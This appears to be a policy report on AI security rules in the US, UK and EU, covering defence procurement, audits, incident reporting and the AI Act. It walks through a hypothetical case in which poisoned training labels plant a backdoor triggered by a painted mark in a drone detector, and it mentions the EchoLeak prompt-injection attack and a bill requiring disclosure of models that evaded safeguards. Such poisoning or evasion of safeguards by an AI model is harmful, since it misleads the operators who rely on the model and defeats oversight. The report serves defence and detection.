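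Congress also gave itself few ways to enforce the deadlines. Under Section 1533, the Secretary must brief the committees within 30 days of completing each task, so an unfinished task never triggers a briefing. None of the four sections sets a penalty for lateness. In Section 1509, Congress limited the money for a command-and-control project until the Secretary provided a framework for it. It could have attached a similar condition to the AI policy.

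Contractors may wait much longer. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* estimates that changes to the procurement rules can take two to four years or more. *CMMC For AI* (2026), by Crowell & Moring, another law firm, notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and became final only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the Section 1513 requirements would be ready in about autumn 2031. The Section 1533 assessment team would have closed by then and passed its duties to another office, since its mandate ends on 31 December 2030.

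### Cost, overlap and the case for using contracts

CMMC, which Congress told the Pentagon to build on, is now under review. On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase, due in November 2026, which would have required outside assessors to confirm that contractors met the rules. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), officials blamed prohibitive costs, especially for small businesses, and a shortage of assessors. Under the first phase, which continues, contractors assess themselves against NIST's standard for protecting sensitive information, and the government checks some of them.

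Section 1513 has not yet required anything of contractors, but industry's public complaints about CMMC indicate what firms are likely to object to. According to the suspension memo, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, costs, delays and the shortage of assessors were "forcing innovative new entrants and small businesses to opt out". The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that over half favoured a pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Contractors also complained that officials mark sensitive documents inconsistently. Firms could likewise struggle to tell whether a model's weights or training pictures need protection.

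Duplicate paperwork is another complaint. The Cyber AB, CMMC's accreditation body, defends the programme but supports cutting repeated documentation. A firm that hosts AI and has met the existing standard already controls access to its servers, so making it prove this again would add cost but little security. The overlap is smaller for a firm that trains AI, because the existing standard covers confidentiality, and a firm could meet it in full while training a detector on wrong labels. Congress asked for an extension of existing schemes, which allows the Pentagon to accept the old evidence and test only for the new requirements.

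It is unclear who would do the testing. If the Pentagon added AI to CMMC as it now stands, model trainers would mostly assess their own searches for backdoors. Assessment firms have asked how the Pentagon will prove that its suppliers follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that it still has to resolve this. She wants continuous checks instead of point-in-time assessments. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. By late October the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

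Supporters of Section 1513 reply that contracts can influence suppliers who don't follow advice. A developer can ignore the joint guidance on training data without penalty, but it risks losing a contract if it ignores one of the clauses. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, argues that procurement requirements give vendors a market incentive to design security in from the start. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's buying power to influence standards well beyond defence.

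This argument is strongest for firms that depend on the Pentagon. A start-up with plenty of civilian customers may give up defence work, a concern raised in the CMMC memo, and a large AI company can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Contracts also don't bind companies that never sign one. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the security of the leading AI companies as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

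A bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand, which is not yet law, would impose stricter duties on only the largest suppliers. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who has access to their model weights, report any theft of the weights within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The threshold would spare the small businesses that found CMMC too expensive, but it would also exempt a small firm that trains the drone's detector.

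## Staff, oversight and incident reporting in the Pentagon

The Pentagon divides responsibility for AI security among several offices, and some of them are short of staff. In October 2026 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of how the department oversees its use of AI. The GAO found that the main forum for coordinating that oversight had gone months without meeting. The department also has no central programme for collecting reports of AI failures, although a House subcommittee proposed one in May 2026.

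### Who is responsible for what

The Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, sets cybersecurity policy, including rules for new ways of working with AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Davies signed guidance on the subject in August. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads AI policy and adoption. The armed services and other components of the department, such as its intelligence agencies, carry out these policies with their own staff. The operational test office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports on them to the Secretary and Congress.

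| Office | What it might do about a backdoor in the drone's detector |
|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer | Set the rules for protecting the training data |
| CDAO | Write the standards for assessing the model |
| Armed service that owns the drone | Relabel the pictures, retrain the model and decide whether to keep flying |
| Operational test office | Insist that the trials include marked tanks |

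Each of these jobs is necessary, but nobody's main job is to find the backdoor. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This lower position could make it harder for the CDAO to settle a dispute with the Chief Information Officer or one of the services.

Responsibility for the department's networks is even more scattered. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act lists five officials and commands with a role, and would require the Secretary to name one official accountable for the networks. That official would not necessarily be accountable for wrong labels that a contractor delivered.

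### The October 2026 audit

GAO looked at "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe, trustworthy and lawful. Security is only one part of that approach. The department's ethical principles call for testing a system's security throughout its life, but also cover bias, human judgement and the ability to switch a system off. GAO assessed policies and staffing, so its audit doesn't show how well any model would resist an attack.

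GAO surveyed ten components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI. CDAO officials told GAO the department had reported 378 uses by February 2026 and that the real number was probably higher. The ten cases are less than 3% of that total, and GAO cautioned against generalising from them.

Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies or begun to, but their answers about individual systems were less reassuring. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks. The answers about monitoring matter most for defence against attacks, because tests before deployment can miss a backdoor. However, the survey dates from the summer of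 2025, and the components were describing their own work.

GAO found that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped them with problems they faced during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the audit, cites the Air Force, which had trouble learning from other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure. The council now meets again but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Even a well-run council would be too slow to warn the Navy about a labelling firm that the Army had caught supplying bad data, but it could agree on how components should share such warnings.

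*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that the division that runs the responsible AI programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. CDAO officials thought further hiring was unlikely while they restructured. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. One of the ten posts was for an ethicist, so the number of vacancies does not measure the shortage of security specialists. An earlier GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and so could not forecast how many people it would need.

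In the survey, the Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms, which would make it hard to check for poisoning. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where a successful attack could do more harm.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026. Given that delay and the little prospect of hiring, the Pentagon's agreement is weak evidence that either problem will be fixed soon.

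### Training under Section 1515

Section 1515 of the 2026 act gives the Chief Information Officer until 18 December 2026 to revise the mandatory cybersecurity course for troops and civilian employees. The new version must cover the "unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence", but Congress did not specify topics or a minimum length.

A month before the deadline, the Pentagon had announced changes for its cybersecurity staff, a much smaller group. Mark Gorak, an official in Davies's office, said that every cybersecurity job would have AI as a "fundamental requirement in training" (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). He put the cyber workforce at about 240,000 and the shortage at 24,000. The department now gives applicants timed practical tests and lets them use AI. There was no public sign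 of a revised course for everyone else.

Section 1515 is worded so loosely that a few slides on phishing emails written with AI might satisfy its training requirement, though they would teach staff nothing about attacks on AI systems. The requirement also doesn't cover contractors, including the people who label the drone's pictures.

### Insiders, and what operators should notice

An insider is someone with permission to use a system who harms it, deliberately or through carelessness. AI gives insiders some unusual ways to do harm. A labeller can plant a backdoor, and an engineer can steal years of work by copying one file of model weights.

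Ordinary work on AI can look much like theft or sabotage, because engineers move huge files every day and labellers make thousands of changes. Supervisors therefore need more specific signs, such as a copy of the weights on a computer that nobody uses for training, a labeller who keeps editing pictures outside the assigned batch, or a training run that went ahead after a failed hash check. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, which is a reason to rely mainly on access limits and two-person approval, since they work without anyone having to suspect a colleague.

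Operators see a different part of the problem. They should learn to notice:

- errors that cluster around one place, type of vehicle or marking
- a confident label that disagrees with radar or with what a person can plainly see
- an assistant that asks permission for something unrelated to the task
- a summary that leaves out or adds an important fact.

None of these proves an attack, and operators should not have to diagnose one. They should save the raw input, the time, the place and the model's version, because a screenshot of a wrong label is of little use to an engineer. Training exercises should mix attacks with ordinary mistakes. Otherwise operators may start to distrust a good detector, which would also help the enemy.

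### The demand for speed

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force and for adopting leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute. The board could therefore waive a test required only by Pentagon guidance, but not a duty in the 2026 act. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

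The operational test office had already lost about half its people. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from roughly 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, saying that some of its functions were redundant. The whole department lost a little over 10% of its civilian workforce that year, or 78,000 people, and Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reports that GAO found little analysis of the effects. The services run most operational tests themselves, so the cut to the test office did not stop testing, but it left fewer independent officials to object when a test plan leaves out decoys or poisoned data.

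Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. GAO likewise describes faster adoption as one of the goals of responsible AI. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent, precise answers make people trust a model too much. This seems to conflict with their first argument, but both could be true of the same unit if it trusts the model until the first embarrassing failure. Neither their article nor GAO's audit measures how often this happens, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

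Early testing saves time if it catches serious faults often enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose testing delays each new detector by three weeks, and a serious fault discovered in the field grounds the drones for 20 weeks. Testing then saves time on average if it catches such a fault in more than 3 / 20 = 15% of versions. If automated tools cut the delay to one week, the threshold falls to 5%. This calculation leaves out the deaths that a faulty detector might cause.

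The House committee's May draft tries to combine the two aims. It would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, with adversarial testing, supply-chain checks and a register of each version's security status. Thirty days is enough to run thousands of automated attacks on a chatbot. Field trials like DARPA's would take longer, but the proposal covers platforms such as GenAI.mil, not a drone's detector.

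### The proposed programme for reporting AI incidents

The same draft would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

1. causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
2. operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
3. materially degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions
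4. behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The fourth item covers near misses. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could, for example, affect a mission or lead to unauthorised behaviour. The person reporting does not have to show that an enemy was involved, which is sensible because an attack can look like an ordinary fault.

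Reports would go promptly to an official chosen by the Secretary. That official would decide whether each one needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response, look for trends and issue alerts. The official would also coordinate programme-level and department-wide responses, which might include retesting or limits on use. A department-wide problem would also require a written corrective action plan, and someone would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before operational use continued. The Pentagon would send Congress yearly figures from 2027 to 2031.

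Troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" could report through a protected channel. The department could not punish anyone, or take action against their contract, for a good-faith report "alone".

The law firm Wiley sets out contractors' likely objections in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). It calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and points out that the draft does not define harm or make clear who must report. It also considers the protection weaker than contractors might hope, because it covers only penalties based on the report "alone". A company that reported a backdoor could still lose its contract because of the backdoor itself. Firms might respond by showing the government fewer unfinished models.

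The objection to breadth is partly justified, because every detector makes mistakes, and the official would get too many reports to handle if each wrong label on a tank counted as a near miss. The Pentagon could solve this by asking for reports only when errors clearly exceed the rate found in testing or form a pattern. The complaint about "alone" is weaker, since no government could promise to keep buying a detector it knows is compromised. But it could promise not to penalise a firm for the delay and cost of fixing a flaw that the firm itself reported.

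The proposal is not law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the whole act by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk, and the House passed a bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers' versions still differed. The definitions above come from the May draft, so they need checking against the cybersecurity title of the final act. The December text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and a trial of automated tools for protecting AI systems' data.

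### One report, from analyst to remedy

Suppose the programme existed as drafted, and an analyst noticed that the drone's detector kept calling tanks "truck" near one depot. The analyst has identified 20 tanks there by eye, and the detector has mislabelled nine. Its normal error rate is 10%, so two errors would be typical. If errors were independent, the chance of nine or more would be

Σ<sub>*k*=9…20</sub> C(20, *k*) × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.9<sup>20−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.00006

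Even if the drones watch 200 such sites, there is only about a 1% chance that luck alone would produce a cluster this bad at any of them. Six errors would be much weaker evidence against chance, because about two of the 200 sites would reach that number by luck. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but haze over the depot could cause the same pattern.

1. Report. The analyst sends the original images, the times, the location and the model's version. The cause is still unknown, but the drop in reliability is enough to make this a covered incident.
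2. Sort. The official treats it as a programme-level problem, because every drone with this detector may share the fault. Until engineers find the cause, operators check each "truck" by eye.
3. Diagnose. Investigators see that all nine tanks carry the same small painted mark. They add the mark to pictures of tanks from other places, and the detector calls those trucks too, which rules out haze. An older version of the model, trained before the labelling firm's last delivery, gets the same pictures right. This suggests poisoned data.
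4. Trace. Provenance records link the marked training pictures to one account at the firm. Two other programmes bought labels from the same firm, so the official raises the case to department-wide.
5. Fix. The drones go back to the older version. The team removes the firm's pictures or has someone else relabel them, retrains the model and tests it on real tanks with the mark.
6. Warn. The other programmes receive a classified alert. If the enemy learned that its mark no longer worked, it might switch to a second one that nobody had found.

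Other findings at the third step would have led elsewhere:

| Finding | Likely cause | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked tanks at the depot also get wrong labels, but only in haze | Weather | Local: warn the analysts there |
| The mark fools the old and new versions alike | Evasion, or a backdoor in the shared base model | Programme-level, or department-wide if others use that base model |
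| Only one drone makes the errors | A faulty camera or a damaged model file | Local: inspect the drone |

The draft leaves two weak points in this process. It sets no deadline beyond "prompt", so the report could still be with the analyst's unit while the tanks moved. A department-wide rating also halts use until someone confirms the fix, which would give a programme manager a reason to argue for a lower rating. The official should therefore be independent of the programmes. The CDAO has the relevant expertise but is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. The test office is more independent but would need more people.

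### Civilian channels for sharing reports

Wiley notes that no federal programme tracks AI incidents comprehensively. Civilian organisations instead have several partial channels. The best known is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number and includes EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. A 2015 cybersecurity law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government. MITRE runs a scheme in which organisations submit AI incidents and members see anonymised versions. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects mostly press reports of harm from AI.

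| Channel | Who sees a report | Use in the case of the marked tank |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Everyone | Little, unless the fault is in a widely used product |
| Sharing under the 2015 law | Government and participating companies | Good for signs of a break-in at the labelling firm, poor for a painted mark |
| MITRE's scheme | Members | Good for describing the poisoning method, if someone volunteers it |
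| AI Incident Database | Everyone | None while the case is secret |

The future of two of these channels has been uncertain. The 2015 law is due to expire in December 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which supports a House provision to extend it through 2035. The CVE programme had a contracting crisis in 2025. In June 2026 lawmakers planned an amendment to write CISA's role in the programme into law, according to DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026).

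The analyst's full report contains secret images, so no civilian channel could accept it. But the labelling firm may also work for hospitals or car makers, and a classified alert would never reach them. The Pentagon would need a way to release a version that named the firm or the method without revealing the drone, the depot or the mark.

### The Senate bill on commercial models

The Banks–Gillibrand bill of October 2026, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require the largest AI contractors to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days, in addition to the 72-hour rule for thefts of model weights. Vincent reports that these contractors would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without being asked. The Secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Banks said the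 aim was to "stop insider threats".

For vulnerabilities, the seven days would start only when the company discovered that the problem was material, and a company could spend months deciding that. The $100 million threshold may also cause arguments, because a company might count as large by its contract's ceiling but not by what the department had spent. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies, each contract worth "up to" $200 million.

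The bill would give the Pentagon earlier warning about the models behind GenAI.mil and those it is bringing onto classified networks under May 2026 agreements with eight companies. It would do little about the drone's detector, because the detector's maker and labelling firm are both probably too small for the bill to cover. The House proposal would be more useful for them, because a worker at the labelling firm who saw colleagues sharing passwords could report it directly to the Pentagon.

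## Rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's security code for AI is voluntary, but the Ministry of Defence has binding rules for its own systems. The European Union's AI Act requires many civilian systems to resist attack but exempts systems used only for military purposes. For most of these civilian systems, the requirement was to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

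Suppose a government watches its border with cameras on towers, and a model detects people in the video and alerts guards. Smugglers could try to hide from the model with patterned clothing or foil blankets, or bribe someone at the firm that labels the training pictures. The rules that apply depend on which country runs the cameras and what it uses them for.

### Britain's voluntary code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which cover a system's life from design to disposal. The examples in the last column apply the principles to the border detector.

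| Phase | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: train staff, design for security, assess threats, keep people responsible | List the ways smugglers might hide or tamper with the data |
| Development | 5–9: protect assets, infrastructure and supply chain, document data, test | Record where each training picture came from |
| Deployment | 10: inform users | Tell guards when the detector is likely to fail |
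| Maintenance | 11–12: update and monitor | Watch for sudden or gradual falls in detections |
| End of life | 13: dispose of data and models | Delete the training pictures securely |

Most of the code's duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who put it to use; and data custodians, who control the data. If a border agency buys the detector, the maker is the developer and the agency is the system operator. One organisation can have several roles. The code probably doesn't cover a company that only resells models, so an agency that buys from a reseller might not be told about a weakness the maker knows of.

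The British government's requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should") are both voluntary. Developers and operators "shall" ensure that a system withstands adversarial attacks, but only "should" use independent security testers. The government sets no pass mark, so a developer could try a few attacks of its own and truthfully report that its system withstood them. "Withstand" can't mean stopping every attack, because the government accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with safeguards, and its cyber agency doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully fixed.

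To address poisoning, the code requires developers who train on public data to document where they got it, because they will probably discover any poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record should include at least the web address and time of collection, so that developers can check whether a reported attack affected their dataset. They must also publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they supply to others. Operators should be able to restore a known good version, and must adapt their recovery plans to attacks on AI.

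Most of the evidence for the code so far concerns its popularity. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, received 123 responses when it consulted on the plan. About 80% of respondents supported the plan, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents could support a voluntary code without committing to follow it, so these figures do not show how many organisations follow the code or whether their systems are harder to attack.

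### The ETSI standard

The British government wrote the code partly as a draft for an international standard. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, expanded the 13 principles into 72 provisions in a technical specification that April. In December it issued a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it says national standards bodies had approved by vote. The current version is 2.1.1.

The ETSI standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. DSIT (2025) promised to update the British code to match the standard.

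A buyer can make ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) binding by writing it into a contract, but following the standard doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. Its Estonian catalogue entry lists no linked EU directive or regulation.

### The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI

British forces must follow a stricter document, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, so it would apply to an army version of the border detector.

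Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper assurance. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report from the ministry, states that all of them had done so. If an AI system moves from a development team to another organisation, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the system's risk.

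A project's risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact, determines who can approve it:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project |

The ministry's "ethical" risk rating also covers security and robustness, because its ethical principles include reliability. Teams rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. This is a dangerous assumption for attacks on AI, because researchers have broken many defences that looked strong at first. For example, developers might believe that a new filter reduces a detector's risk from severe to moderate, which would allow the Army to approve the detector. If the filter turned out to be useless, the risk would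 still be severe, and the decision should have gone to the top of the ministry. It would be safer to base the rating on what a red team achieved with the filter switched on.

The directive requires teams to define the conditions the AI is meant to work in, such as the terrain, weather and distance for a border camera. They must show that it performs well across those conditions and behaves safely outside them. They must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification, and after retraining they must test both old and new behaviour. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, but the ministry does not set a required amount of evidence. If gaps in the evidence leave too much risk, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

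Security analyses must cover poisoned data and misleading inputs as well as ordinary hacking. Designers should leave attackers as few openings as reasonably practicable, and must tell the risk owner about every known weakness that remains. If an enemy could push the detector outside its intended conditions, the team must also consider how the detector should fail. It might shut down and call for a human lookout, or keep running but warn that its results are unreliable.

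When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, such as a surveillance drone, the team must also work out how military use differs from civilian use and test for any loss of performance, with particular attention to hostile action. This requirement addresses evasion more directly than the Pentagon's guide does.

The directive excludes common office assistants, citing Microsoft's Copilot as an example, if the material they produce is low-risk. This looks unwise, because the EchoLeak attack showed that an attacker could use Copilot to steal confidential files, whatever the user had asked it to write. Users remain responsible for security, but few of them could have prevented that attack.

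### Putting the directive into practice

The ministry's cover note calls the directive in many ways an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry planned to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no later version appears to be public.

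Outsiders have also had trouble seeing how JSP 936 works in practice. In mid-2025 its second part, which contains the detailed guidance, was not public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool for defence AI teams. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon recommends to suppliers as an indication of the evidence the ministry expects. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

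The defence minister Pollard (2025), in *Defence*, told Parliament that AI the ministry buys must meet the same standards as AI it develops itself. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that the duty to monitor AI in use has not yet been written into contracts. It also reports that the ministry opened a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI in April 2026. Previously, awarding a contract worth more than £20 million took 6.5 years on average. Faster buying could get improved models to the troops sooner, but three months is a short time to test a border detector against disguises in different seasons and weather.

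### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, or evasion
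- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Unlike the list for the Pentagon's AI security policy, this one names evasion and data poisoning.

The Act counts AI as high-risk if border authorities use it to detect, recognise or identify people, except when it only checks travel documents. The detector on the towers therefore seems to be high-risk. A version that looked only for boats or vehicles might not be, although smugglers could fool it in the same way and people on an undetected boat could drown.

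A maker can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The maker must document this assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. The argument would be weak for the border detector if guards watch only the video it flags, because they would never see what it missed.

The maker must show that the detector complies before selling it. The maker carries out this assessment itself if the system only detects people, but a system that identifies faces at a distance may need an outside assessor. So neither the EU nor the British code requires an independent red team to attack the detector on the towers.

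EU rules extend further down the supply chain than the American contract rules appear to. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the maker needs to comply, and a breach can now lead to a fine. This requirement would probably cover a labelling firm. The maker could still build on a free, open-source image model without learning what data went into it, because the requirement would not cover the model's publisher.

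### What "appropriate" resilience could mean

The EU has not defined how much resilience is "appropriate". The Act sets no threshold, but it requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Even honest testers can get different scores for the same detector. Suppose it finds 1,000 people in ordinary clothing, and the testers then try three disguises on each of them. The first disguise hides 100 people from the detector, the second 150 and the third 200. Judged by the most effective single disguise, the detector still finds 80%. But a smuggler might choose whichever disguise suits the situation, so the testers could instead use

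*R* = 1 − (people whom at least one disguise hides) / 1,000

If the third disguise hides everyone the others hide, *R* is also 80%. If no two disguises hide the same person, *R* is 1 − 450/1,000 = 55%. Testing a fourth disguise could lower *R* but never raise it, so a maker who tests less will tend to get a better score.

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle questions like this. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, and a maker who follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply. CEN and CENELEC, which do most of this work, have been drafting standards for AI, including its cybersecurity. In July 2026 the European Union cited delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. So far no harmonised standard appears to set an official measure of resistance to attack or a pass mark.

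Until one does, a regulator could compare the system with whatever it replaces, an approach that the British defence directive allows. Suppose guards watching the screens unaided miss 15% of people in disguise, while the detector misses 30%. On this measure the detector alone would fail. If the agency adds a radar that misses 40% of the same people, and the two fail independently, both miss

0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%

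The combined system would pass. But a smuggler who prepares for the cameras may also prepare for the radar, so the testers should measure how often both fail together.

The EU's AI Act also requires makers to tell users what level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested and what could affect that level. A border agency could use this information to compare bids, provided the makers tested similar disguises. A regulator could easily challenge a maker that had tested no disguises, but it would be much harder to prove that detecting 70% of disguised people was not an appropriate level of robustness.

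A high-risk system can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts. This applies only as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements, so regulators should check that the declaration addresses evasion and poisoning.

### The most capable general-purpose models

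Article 55 of the AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as the leading language models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them with adversarial methods, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the models and their physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

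The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 mainly concerns theft, leaks and unauthorised access, not prompt injection. If a company builds a high-risk border assistant on a model covered by Article 55, Article 15 also applies to the assistant. Article 55 does not cover the tower cameras' detector because it is too specialised.

If the Commission judges a code of practice adequate, developers can rely on it to show that they meet these duties. The EU describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because following one does not create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would. This is a compromise between the British and EU approaches, because the duty is binding but following the code is voluntary.

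### Dates and penalties

The July 2026 amendment moved the high-risk dates but left the start date for general-purpose models alone.

| What the rules cover | When they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the border detector | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
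| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The EU's grace period for older systems applies to each type of system, not each unit. A maker who sold one detector in November 2027 could therefore keep selling identical ones to border agencies without meeting Article 15 until August 2030. A significant design change would end the grace period immediately, so the maker would have a reason to delay such a change even if it made the detector harder to fool.

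A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is the lower of the two for small firms and, since the amendment, for slightly larger "small mid-caps", so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to the higher of the same two amounts. Each EU country decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, so a border agency that breaks the rules might not face a fine.

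### What changes if an army uses the detector

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a soldier, a police officer or a private company.

| User and purpose | Main rules on attacks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| British border agency looking for smugglers | The code and ETSI's standard | Only if a contract requires them |
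| British Army watching for enemy troops | JSP 936 | Yes, inside the ministry, and for suppliers through contracts |
| EU border agency looking for smugglers | Article 15 | Yes, from the dates above |
| EU country's army helping that agency | Article 15 | Yes, because the purpose is border control |
| EU country's army watching for enemy troops | None in the AI Act | Depends on national rules |

Moving the detector from the border agency to the army would add duties in Britain and remove them in the EU, although an army is more likely to face a skilled attacker. The EU left military AI out of its rules because member countries are responsible for their own security, and because it considered international law a better framework for it. International law restricts how armies may use force, but it does not specify how to test a detector against patterned clothing.

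The AI Act's military exemption may matter less if the army buys a civilian product. A maker that sells the same detector to civilian and military customers must still meet Article 15 for its civilian sales, and the army benefits from that work. But if the army retrains the detector on classified images for purely military use, the Act does not require anyone to check the new version, and poisoned data could enter during retraining. If the army later lends the retrained detector to border police, the Act applies to that use.

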